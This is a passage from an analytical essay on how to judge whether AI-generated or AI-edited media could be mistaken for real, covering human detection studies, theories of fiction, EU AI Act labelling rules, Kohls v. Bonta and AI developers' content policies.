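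The audiobook in case G raises the separate question of whether listeners recognise the owner of the voice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. A listener can make that mistake and still notice that the recording sounds synthetic, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Müller and Choong's.

For text, the same report cites an experiment in which people took GPT-4o's writing for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. That is a high rate for a model that is now old. Calculating d′ also requires the rate at which people took human writing for human.

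| Experiment | Material | Right on generated items | Right on real items | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Hand-picked portraits | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.2 |
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 84.7% | 85.7% | 2.1 |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed images, 2024 | 63% | about 59% | 0.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photographs | 65.4% | 64.2% | 0.8 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday video | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.6 |
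| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature video | 57% | 64% | 0.5 |
| *DF26* | Video of people speaking | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.8 |
| Müller and Choong | Speech | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.9 |

(These d′ values follow from the pooled percentages. Xue and colleagues calculated d′ for each participant and report a slightly higher average, 0.66.)

Most of the d′ values fall between 0.5 and 0.9, and they haven't obviously declined over time. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people recognised 66.9% of real photographs and took 44.2% of generated images for real, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Generators have improved a lot since then, but viewers have also had practice. Each research team also chooses its own images, so comparing results across years gives little evidence about either trend.

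In some older results, people did worse than chance. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) recounts a finding by Miller and colleagues that people judged white AI-generated faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces. In signal detection terms, d′ was negative, meaning that people noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

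### What moves the judgement

Accuracy varies with what the content shows, though not in a consistent direction. Players of Microsoft's quiz did best on people and worst on landscapes. In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, viewers mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

Tan and colleagues' participants called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic, the highest false-alarm rate of the ten categories, but took only 29.1% of generated receipts for real. When they wrongly rejected a real receipt, they pointed to creases, warping and crooked text, which are all normal on thermal paper. Suspicion therefore offers some protection against the invented restaurant receipt, E, but it also leads to honest people with crumpled receipts being doubted. Participants had the opposite problem with photographs of damaged electronics, taking 43.1% of the fakes for real.

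The evidence conflicts on whether looking longer helps people tell generated content from real. Pavão found that quick answers were close to random and that accuracy improved with longer looks. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers to 60.6% for the slowest. Neither experiment assigned viewing times at random, and people linger over items they find hard, which could hide a benefit from looking longer.

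People can be taught, up to a point, to spot artefacts, the visible faults that generators leave. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on faults such as malformed hands, plastic-looking skin and inconsistent shadows. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. Most of the gain came from real images, where accuracy rose by about 14 points, although with so few analysts the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. Earlier courses, mostly on faces, tended to make people more suspicious of real photographs as a side effect.

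Telling people that some items are fake also changes their answers. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants at first called 63% of images fake, but this tendency shrank after a few images. *Seeing Is Not Believing* describes an experiment with 100 people in which those who first watched clearly labelled AI videos were more doubtful about the human-made videos that followed.

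Age seems to matter mainly later in life. Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers, among people aged 20 to 69. Xue and colleagues also found that older adults performed worse. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend, but they analysed ages 18 to 49 and used a listening task.

Experience helps a little. Players of the listening game, who got feedback after every answer, improved from 67.0% in their first five rounds to 71.0% after more than 15, then levelled off. Frequent users of generative AI did better on Xue and colleagues' videos, but overestimated their own performance by more. The least accurate quarter of participants expected to get 59% right but got 45%. People's confidence is therefore a poor guide to who needs a label.

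### Experiments are not feeds

Every experiment described so far asks people whether the item is real, which alerts them that it might not be. Someone scrolling through a feed gets no such prompt, gives each picture a second or two, and may never consider that a machine made it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research for relying on fixed stimuli and explicit tasks. Experiments may therefore understate how often people accept generated content. But a feed also supplies captions, comments and the name of the account, which can expose a fake or make it more convincing.

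The format of the question also affects accuracy, because the task is easier when people can compare two clips. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers saw pairs of clips and reliably picked out the synthetic one. In theory, a viewer with a d′ of 0.64 gets about 63% right on single clips and about 67% right on pairs. Feeds almost never show a real version of the same scene alongside a synthetic clip, so paired tests probably overstate how well people spot synthetic clips in everyday viewing.

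The selection of images can matter more than any of this. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* reports that one team chose its 450 generated images from a pool of 3,000, keeping those that looked most photorealistic. Kamali and colleagues drew the analysts' test from that same set. Selecting images this way can greatly inflate the error rate. Suppose 15% of a generator's pictures fool people half the time, and the rest fool them 10% of the time. The average error is 16%, but an experiment that uses only the convincing pictures would measure 50%.

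Pavão defends selecting the best images, arguing that people who post generated portraits do the same. That is a good defence for a study of what a determined hoaxer can achieve. But a safety classifier has to handle everything users request, including the many failures, so Tan and colleagues' uncurated images are a better guide for that purpose.

People can also act on a fake without fully believing it. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted a generated picture showing severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. This was probably sensible even if staff thought the picture was likely to be fake. Experiments that count "real" and "AI" answers would not measure this kind of harm.

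### Realism as a score

Some researchers ask people to rate images on a scale instead of labeling them real or generated. Mitrevska and colleagues had 169 people rate generated faces from 0 ("definitely human") to 100 ("definitely AI"). They counted a face as reliably AI-looking only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average rating was above 60. Of the 320 faces, all from fairly old versions of Stable Diffusion, 82 met this criterion. The others averaged 48, close to the middle of the scale.

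A picture can average 48 because many people take it for real and many others don't, not necessarily because everyone is unsure. On those other faces, a typical 41% of raters still gave scores above 70.

Realism scores also depend on the question raters are asked. Kaushik, Biswas and Paul (2025) used two collections of rated images in *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features*. In one, raters gave an overall impression of realness without guidance. In the other, they considered specific factors, such as whether the scene could exist and whether the colours and layout looked natural. Software trained on either collection predicted that collection's ratings well, with rank correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match), but the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.42 on the other collection. The pictures also differed between the collections, but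 Kaushik and colleagues attribute the drop to the rating methods. A threshold such as "realism above 70" therefore means little without the exact question that produced the score.

### How many viewers make a "could"

"Could be mistaken for real" might mean that at least one viewer would make the mistake, that most would, or that a specified percentage would. These readings give very different answers for large audiences.

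Suppose each viewer has a 1% chance of taking a picture for real, independently of the others. Among 1,000 viewers, the expected number of mistakes is ten, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 63% with 1,000 viewers and nearly 100% with 10,000. Almost any picture therefore meets the "at least one viewer" reading of the test once enough people see it.

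It is a strong assumption that viewers' mistakes are independent. Mistakes cluster on particular items, so an average error rate over many pictures is weak evidence about any one of them. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* reports 960 judgements of 96 videos by paid online workers, and finds that pooling ten judgements per video can't identify the fakes that most workers miss. In an extreme case, one picture in 100 would fool everybody and the other 99 would fool nobody. The average error rate would still be 1%, and a random picture with 1,000 viewers would still cause ten mistakes on average, but the chance that it fooled anyone would be only 1%.

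Tan and colleagues' results show how much it matters which reading of the rule is chosen. In the table, each generator's average is used as if it described a single picture seen by 1,000 independent viewers.

| Generator | Share of answers that took its images for real | At least one viewer | At least a quarter | More than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 51.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
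| Flux-2-Max | 49.0% | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 47.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 37.6% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 16.9% | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 7.0% | Yes | No | No |

Participants accepted only 64.2% of the real photographs and 48.7% of the real receipts as real, so real receipts would fail the majority reading. A fairer measure compares generated items with real ones of the same kind. Participants accepted Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures about four fifths as often as real photographs, which describes the result better than saying they accepted about half.

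None of the laws with a realism test specifies what share of viewers a picture must fool. The European Commission's concern for easily misled viewers fits a fixed share below half better than a majority. Any particular share would be somewhat arbitrary, but without one, two people can agree on every fact about a picture, including how many viewers it would fool, and still disagree about whether it meets the test.

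### If everything photographic passes

Once generators are good enough that people accept every photorealistic output as readily as a photograph, testing whether a picture could be mistaken for real only checks whether it looks like a photograph. The test still excludes the cartoon of the mayor, B, but a simple rule about style would too.

The experiments suggest that this point is close for some kinds of content. Viewers could barely tell Pavão's portraits, Veo 3's text-to-video clips and Gemini-3-Pro-Image's evidence photographs from real ones, with a d′ of 0.2 or 0.3. Companies have released newer generators since, so the current figures are probably lower still. On the "at least one viewer" reading, the test stopped distinguishing between photorealistic pictures years ago.

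Some viewers also judge whether a scene is believable. Tan and colleagues describe a generated picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. The textures and lighting were convincing, and all four AI models in their comparison classified it as real. One participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) similarly describes users of OpenAI's Sora app checking whether objects in videos obey the laws of physics.

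Plausibility will still separate a flying sphinx from a flooded street however good the rendering gets. But it mostly excludes cases that were never very dangerous. A hoaxer can choose a believable scene, such as the flood (C) or the mayor taking cash (A).

Setting can distinguish cases that plausibility can't, such as a flood shown as news and a flood used as game scenery. Labels are part of the setting, and they may matter more as the picture itself contains fewer clues. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded brain activity in 30 people and found no clear difference between responses to generated and real faces, but responses varied somewhat with the label.

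Setting is little help in deciding what to refuse, though, because the model can't see the future caption. A refusal rule based on appearance alone is becoming a rule against photorealism, so the developer needs another criterion to tell A from C. The obvious candidates are that A shows an identifiable person and accuses him of a crime, and neither depends on how many viewers the picture would fool.

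## When content counts as obviously fictional

Content can be called fictional on at least three grounds: its subject is impossible, its style shows that someone made it up, or its setting indicates that the audience isn't meant to believe it. Phrases like "obviously fictional" don't distinguish between these grounds, but each can hold without the others.

Only the style of B, the cartoon of the mayor taking cash, shows that it is invented, because mayors can take bribes and nothing about a busy news feed suggests that the cartoon is fiction. Many satirists exaggerate until the story is absurd, but if F, the satirical news article, is deadpan, it depends on its setting, and readers have little to go on except the name of the site. If the novel in G, the cloned voice reading a novel, is about dragons and someone posts a minute of the recording without a title or credits, only the dragons show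 that the story is invented, because the narration sounds like any person reading aloud.

The three grounds also prevent different false beliefs. B's style makes it clear that no camera recorded the scene, but a viewer could still believe that the bribe happened. The dragons in G make it clear that the story is fictional, but a listener could still believe that a real person narrated it. The European Commission says that cloning a voice for fictional characters, for example in audiobooks, doesn't create a deep fake "when there is no deception as to the identity of the narrators". A rule that exempts fiction therefore has to specify which false belief it is meant to prevent.

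### Pretence, make-believe and lies

The philosopher John Searle argued in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) that nothing in the wording or meaning of a text makes it fiction. The same sentence could appear in a novel and in a newspaper, and the difference lies in what the author is doing with it. People who assert something commit themselves to its truth, should be able to give evidence for it and should believe it. Novelists write what look like assertions without taking on those commitments, and conventions they share with readers make this possible.

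Searle calls this pretending, but distinguishes it from pretending in order to deceive. Someone who imitates President Nixon to get past the Secret Service is trying to fool people, while someone who imitates Nixon in a game of charades isn't.

F fits this account well, since its author uses the form of a report without vouching for the contents. But on Searle's view, F is fiction because of its author's intention, which can't be observed by a reader who has never heard of the site or by a classifier that receives only the text. If Searle is right, such a classifier can detect only signs that usually accompany fiction, such as exaggeration.

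Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) puts more weight on how people use a work. Children playing in a wood may agree that tree stumps are bears. The stumps are then props, and a stump hidden in a thicket makes it true in the game that a bear is there, even before anyone finds it. Walton treats novels, paintings and films as props too. A work is fiction if its function is to guide such imagining, and that function depends on the community that uses it. Cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story could therefore serve as fiction, even without an author.

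This suits generated content, whose author is often unclear. It also explains why realism is no evidence against fiction, since the photorealistic flood, C, is a better prop for a disaster film if it looks real.

Walton's theory is less useful for separating A, the photorealistic picture of the mayor, from B. He counts practically all pictures as fiction in his sense, because someone looking at a picture of a mill imagines seeing a mill. Both A and B therefore qualify. A viewer can also imagine a scene while believing that it happened, so content that invites make-believe can still mislead people.

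Theories of lying deal with belief more directly. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams held that people lie only if they assert something they believe to be false and intend to deceive the hearer. Don Fallis dropped the requirement of an intention to deceive in *What Is Lying?* (2009), where he defined lying as stating something you believe to be false while thinking that a norm against saying false things is in force. His definition includes a witness who denies what everyone in the courtroom knows he did and doesn't expect to be believed. It excludes actors, who don't think the norm applies to their lines.

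A person can deceive without asserting anything. Immanuel Kant's example was a man who packs his luggage so that onlookers will conclude he is leaving on a journey. Someone who posts picture A without a caption, hoping people will draw the obvious conclusion, does much the same thing.

These accounts all depend on what people believed or intended, so they miss cases where a falsehood spreads without deceit. Suppose the satirist publishes F on a site whose regular readers know not to expect the truth. A newcomer takes a screenshot, believes the story and shares it as true. Ten thousand people may end up thinking that the mayor is corrupt, although nobody lied or meant to deceive. Unlike a rule against lying, a realism test that ignores intent can address that outcome.

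### Claude's sincere and performative assertions

Anthropic uses a similar distinction in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. The constitution sets out how Claude should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its honesty norms cover sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not performative assertions, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. Claude therefore isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, lists objections it doesn't share or plays a role.

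A user who asks Claude for a satirical article about the mayor knows that Claude isn't reporting a crime. Fiction reasonably has a limit, though. If a user sets up a role-play with a human character and then sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI, the question is no longer part of the game, and the constitution doesn't let Claude deny being one.

But the definition depends on what "both speakers" know, and an output that leaves the conversation reaches people who weren't part of it. E is a receipt for a meal that nobody ate. Claude hasn't deceived the user by making it, because the user knows it is invented, but the employer's accounts department doesn't know that.

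The honesty norms in Anthropic's constitution for Claude cover Claude's own assertions. Whether Claude should help with someone else's deception falls under the constitution's guidance on avoiding harm, which has Claude weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits of helping. That seems the right place for the question, but it means the sincere/performative distinction can establish only that making the receipt wouldn't be a lie to the user, not whether Claude should make it.

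### "Evidently" fictional works in EU law

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act gives deployers a lighter disclosure duty for deep fakes that form part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work or programme. This rule is rarely needed for depictions of impossible subjects, because the Act's definition of a deep fake already excludes most of them.

The categories are wide. The European Commission defines a creative work as one that involves creative choices and isn't mainly functional or technical. A satirical work uses humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures. A fictional work is a cultural work with an "imaginary, but verisimilitude setting", which presumably means an invented but believable one. Since almost any picture involves some creative choice, the rule's limits depend mostly on the word "evidently".

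The work's nature has to be evident to the people who encounter it, and content that might be unclear or ambiguous to them doesn't qualify. The Commission lists three factors:

- whether the content uses a format or style typical of the category, such as irony or exaggeration in satire
- whether people associate the platform, medium or place with such works
- what the audience expects, for example in a cinema or a video game

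If F were a deadpan video bulletin with a deepfake of the mayor, it would probably count as obviously fictional on a well-known satire channel, because it would do well on the second and third factors there. It probably wouldn't count if an unfamiliar account posted it on a general video platform.

A deployer whose work qualifies must still disclose that AI made or altered the content, but may do so in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The Commission doesn't prescribe a method, but it requires a notice that people can't easily miss and that reaches them by the time they first see the content. For a feature film, an opening title might achieve this without hampering enjoyment. This is harder for a ten-second joke, because a conspicuous notice may well spoil the timing. Covington reports that the draft code of practice on labelling called for labels to remain visible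 throughout short videos.

The lighter duty affects only disclosure. A satirical deep fake of a mayor can carry an adequate notice and still infringe the mayor's data protection rights or someone's copyright.

The Commission gives examples on both sides. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since the Commission doesn't explain each one.

| Deep fake | Lighter duty? | What seems to decide it |
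|---|---|---|
| A film with de-aged or dead actors, in a cinema or on a streaming service | Yes | Setting |
| A politician in a scene clearly meant to mock policies he supported | Yes | Style |
| Game imagery that simulates real people | Yes | Setting |
| A teleshopping-style video in which simulated people use a product | No | Commercial purpose |
| Celebrities apparently doing things that never happened | No | No satirical or fictional purpose |
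| Realistic Holocaust scenes on public social media | No | Setting |

The Holocaust example shows most clearly how setting can make the difference, because a feature film could presumably include the same scene and qualify. The celebrity example fits less well because it depends on the lack of a fictional or satirical purpose, while the test is supposed to depend on what the audience can see. If an image has a satirical purpose that nobody notices, that purpose shouldn't help it qualify under the "evidently" requirement.

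Content can't qualify if it is exclusively informative or commercial and recognisable as such. Covington quotes the May 2026 draft as excluding content that "primarily" served such a purpose, so the final wording leaves more room for an advertisement that is also a short comic film. But if a deep fake is both informative and creative, the informative character "should always prevail", and the standard labelling duty applies.

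This priority is easy to defend for a documentary, whose viewers want to learn what happened and may take a generated scene as evidence. It works less well for satire, because satire by the Commission's definition criticises real politics and real people, and much of it tells the audience something true. Taken literally, the rule requires the standard label for a comedy programme that explains an actual planning decision with a deep fake of the mayor, since the programme is both satirical and informative. The Commission's example of the mocked politician suggests a narrower reading, under which commenting on real events doesn't by itself make a work informative. It is unclear which reading the authorities will adopt.

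### Does a label cure realism?

A label might reveal that content is fiction when neither the content nor its setting does. It works only if people notice it, believe it and then disregard what they saw.

Many readers don't notice labels. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news-style article that was labelled as an advertisement. Only 17, or 7%, recognised it as advertising. Advertising isn't satire, but the label served a similar purpose, to override the strong impression that the page was news.

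People can also recognize satire but misread what the comedian is asserting. *The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) studied 332 viewers of *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that Colbert only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

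Explicit labels from satirists seem to help. Garrett and Poulsen (2019), in *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, compared three kinds of flag on inaccurate political posts. A flag identifying the publisher as a self-described source of humour reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them. Warnings from fact-checkers or other users had no detectable benefit. One plausible explanation is that readers who distrust fact-checkers have no reason to doubt a publisher that says it is joking.

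Viewers find it harder to disregard what they have seen. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some had been warned that the video was fake. Warnings reduced the video's influence, but many participants still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. This is evidence against the idea that a label makes picture A harmless, since a viewer could know that the picture is fake and still think a little worse of the mayor.

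Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. If audiences get used to labels on parody, they may take an unlabelled parody for news.

All of this assumes that the label stays with the content, but the two are often separated. A screenshot of F can show the headline without the site's name. Anyone can crop a notice out of the corner of a picture, and a notice large enough to survive cropping may ruin the picture.

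In July 2024 the YouTuber Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the US vice president. In it, an AI copy of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls in court. The video's title was "Kamala Harris Ad PARODY" (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, 2025). Elon Musk reposted the video on his platform X, and the Associated Press reported that his post didn't mention parody. According to Kohls's complaint, there were more than 100 million views.

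Reposts can easily outweigh whatever the original publisher does to identify a parody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parody gets 1 million views on its own channel and 10 million through reposts. If 90% of viewers on the channel and 30% of those who see a repost learn that it is a parody, then 3.9 million of the 11 million viewers know, or about 35%. Even a label that informed every viewer on the original channel would raise that only to about 36%.

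EU law deals with this only in part. The European Commission wants each new viewer to get the disclosure, and it expects deployers to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms, to keep labels in place when partners distribute their content. But that duty covers only the foreseeable audience and doesn't bind people who merely repost. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve labels. The EU's Digital Services Act goes a little further by listing prominent markings among the measures that the largest platforms may use to reduce systemic risks. Still, there may be nobody with a clear duty to restore a label once it is lost.

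### Kohls v. Bonta

California tried to create such a duty. On 17 September 2024, after denouncing the Harris video, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on election "deepfakes" (in American usage, usually convincing fakes of people or events). AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain content, while AB 2839 applied to the people who distribute it. Kohls sued the same day, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the blogger Kelly Chang Rickert later challenged the laws too.

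AB 2839 prohibited knowingly distributing, with malice, "materially deceptive" audio or visual media about elections. The term covered digitally made or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" of what it shows. For candidates, the content also had to portray something they didn't do or say and be reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. The ban applied for 120 days before an election and, for some content, 60 days afterwards. One of the legislature's examples was a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe, which describes picture A if the mayor is running for re-election.

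The law exempted satire that carried a disclosure. It also prohibited removing the disclosure or knowingly republishing the content without it.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The parties disagreed first about how much satire the law covered. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argued that it mostly didn't cover satire, because reasonable viewers don't take satire for a record of events. Some of the memorandum's examples rely on an impossible subject, such as Donald Trump's face on Superman's body, and others on their setting, such as a *Saturday Night Live* sketch or a report in the satirical outlet the Onion. The state added that the law wouldn't cover a parody merely because some people believed it.

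Mendez disagreed because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and the state had earlier conceded that a voter could have concluded the Harris video was real. He also reasoned that content only has to falsely appear authentic "in some respect", and the copied voices did.

Under the state's test, a reasonable viewer had to take the video as a whole for a record of something that happened, while Mendez treated a convincing voice as enough. The state's reading seems closer to the words "authentic record of the content depicted". But when Mendez asked whether the law covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position, even though that video had started the case. This badly weakened the claim that a reasonable person could tell.

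The second dispute was about the exemption for labelled satire, which California presented as extra protection but Mendez considered compelled speech. The required text size would often make the notice fill the whole screen, and a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state suggested striking only the size requirement. Mendez refused, because the remaining rule would single out satire for labelling while leaving more harmful, humourless fakes unlabelled.

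The objection about size is convincing, but it applies only to one badly drafted requirement. A small notice, or one at the end, would avoid the problem. The objection about the joke would also count against the EU's lighter duty, at least for short comic videos. Its strength probably depends on the joke. The Harris video's title said it was a parody, and people who knew that still found it funny, so at least some forms of notice probably would not have ruined it.

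Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available. Defamation and privacy law already offered some remedies. California could have limited the ban to falsehoods about matters like the time and place of voting, or let only harmed candidates sue, instead of anyone who received the content. It could also have relied more on counter-speech, such as the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

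California replied that corrections come too late. Its expert described deepfakes as "sticky", meaning they continue to influence viewers who know they are fake. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic also argued, in a brief supporting the law, that counter-speech is insufficient. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments support this argument, but it also undermines the exemption for labelled satire. If a deepfake harms a candidate even when viewers know it is fake, a label won't prevent the harm. If labels do prevent it, a prompt correction should do at least some good too.

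Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague, mainly because its test for harm refers to "electoral prospects", and the same fake video can please a candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. The ruling gives much less reason to think that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person" is too vague on its own, although the state's silence about the Harris video did not help show that the phrase is clear.

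The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs from California's enforcement of AB 2839. AB 2655, the platform law, failed on a different ground. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported Mendez's decision against it in August 2025, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains that he found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

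California has asked the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals to reinstate AB 2655. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the challengers defend the Section 230 ruling and argue that the law also violates the First Amendment. The court could decide the case on Section 230 alone, without considering how the law treats satire.

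## When AI editing counts as assistance

D is a news photograph of a real scene from which an AI tool has removed the noise. The tool changed most of the pixels, so a rule covering all "AI-altered" pictures would treat D much like a fabrication. Rules usually avoid this by exempting edits that leave the meaning unchanged. If people learn the same things from the edited version as from the original, the edit doesn't give them any new false beliefs.

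This works better than counting changed pixels. Changing €18 to €78 on a genuine restaurant receipt alters very few pixels, but it could let someone cheat an employer out of €60.

### Where the idea fails

An edit can preserve a message and still mislead people about its source. For example, someone could turn a mayor's written statement into a recording in the mayor's voice.

An edit can also make an existing falsehood more convincing. If picture A, the photorealistic image of the mayor taking cash, showed him with six fingers on one hand, repairing the hand would add no new false claim. But more viewers would believe the accusation, because the repair would remove the best clue that the picture is fake.

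Sometimes it is also unclear whether an edit has changed a picture's meaning, because that depends partly on what people use the picture for. Noise-removal software has to estimate what the speckle hides, and it can get this wrong. In most news photographs the error would not matter. But if the software turns a smudge into a legible number plate while the police are looking for a car, a technical correction has produced false evidence.

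### The exceptions in Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to put machine-readable marks on their output and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. It exempts AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing" and AI that doesn't substantially alter the input data or its semantics (what the data conveys).

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content, for example to correct obvious errors, meet layout or accessibility requirements, or follow a sector's usual practices. Editing is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission uses the same words to explain when an alteration is substantial, so the two exceptions overlap heavily. Only the standard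 editing exception expressly rules out new content, which is probably why the Commission can exempt AI translation even though software generates all of the translated text.

The exceptions apply to individual edits, not whole products. An app that can both sharpen photographs and swap faces has to mark the face-swapped images, but not the sharpened photographs.

The Commission gives long lists of examples, and the table groups some of them.

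| Material | Exempt | Needs a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spelling, grammar, minor polishing, translation | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Light and colour | Minor corrections; colouring a black-and-white picture | Extreme changes that alter the message |
| People and objects | Blurring faces; deleting a background | Adding, replacing or removing them in a way that changes the meaning |
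| Faces and bodies | Removing red-eye | Replacing a face; altering body shape or skin colour |
| Sound | Noise reduction; custom voices for people with disabilities | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

Several entries in these lists depend on how an edit affects meaning, as well as on the type of operation. For example, removing a person from a photograph requires a mark only if it changes the meaning and substance of the picture.

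Some of the exempt operations can change the meaning too. A black-and-white photograph doesn't record colours, so software that adds them has to estimate them. In an old picture of a march, the wrong armband colour could make the marchers look like members of a different party. Deleting the background from a photograph of a mayor's speech could remove rows of empty chairs. Since both exceptions depend on meaning, it seems best to presume that a listed operation is exempt unless it changes the meaning.

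### Minor edits and deep fakes

The AI Act's rule on visible labels is separate from its rule on machine-readable marks. Deployers must add a visible label to a picture only if it is a deep fake. In its guidance on when an edit creates a deep fake, the Commission considers that AI changes to "insignificant substantive or technical aspects" of existing content may affect viewers' judgement too little to count. Its examples include adjusting the lighting, compressing a file and removing a passer-by from the background, but the outcome depends on the context.

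Advertisers can usually extend the background of a product image, replace it for clearly aesthetic reasons or rearrange the products without creating a deep fake. The Commission is stricter about news photographs, warning that substantial AI editing of background details, beyond standard technical and editorial practices, may affect how viewers judge their authenticity.

That difference makes sense. Someone looking at a car advertisement wants to know about the car and probably doesn't care whether the mountain road behind it exists, but a newspaper reader may use a photo's background to work out where something happened and who was there.

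The same edit can therefore need a hidden mark but no visible label. If an agency replaces the car park behind a car with a mountain road, the software has generated new content, so the software's provider probably has to mark the picture. The agency doesn't have to label it, as long as the picture doesn't mislead people about the car.

The agency also has an easier decision because it knows where the advertisement will run, while the provider's software has to decide at once from the picture and the instruction. The complaints about Meta's labels on lightly edited photographs suggest that marking everything as a precaution has drawbacks. Viewers can't see the hidden marks, but platforms can use them to decide what to label.

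### OpenAI's exception for material the user supplies

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) contains a similar exception with a different justification. The model should translate, summarise, paraphrase, format or correct user-supplied material on request, even if the rules on restricted or sensitive content would normally prevent it from producing the result. It must not add new disallowed content, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for harmful activities. The user must provide the material itself, not just a link or title.

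OpenAI justifies this by saying it adds little risk, because the user already has the material and many other tools can translate or reformat it. People also have legitimate reasons to process unpleasant material, such as content moderation.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should comply. The phone numbers are the same in both files, but a spreadsheet makes it easier to send all the alumni an automated message. OpenAI evidently considers this added risk small enough, and leaves some misuse to other safeguards, such as monitoring for unusual activity.

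The two justifications give different answers for the picture of the six-fingered mayor. The tasks that OpenAI lists mostly concern text, so applying its reasoning to a picture is an analogy. If unchanged meaning is enough, a model may repair the hand, because the accusation stays the same. If the test is added risk, it shouldn't, because the repair turns a fake that few people would believe into one that many would. The added-risk test gives the better answer here.

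The Commission and OpenAI disagree in the opposite direction about summaries. A summary of a long speech leaves out most of what the speaker said, so the Commission requires a mark. OpenAI's exception allows the summary because the user already had the whole speech. Both answers are reasonable, since the Commission is deciding what to mark and OpenAI is deciding what to refuse.

OpenAI has since updated its specification several times. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this exception in December 2025 or August 2026, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe. OpenAI then reorganised the document around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them "philosophically and practically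 similar". The exception has therefore probably survived in some form, though its wording may have changed.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. One of the 2025 examples for this exception has the same problem. A user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, and almost any sensible rule would allow that translation. An example about repairing a fake photograph would be more useful.

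### Voices for people who cannot speak
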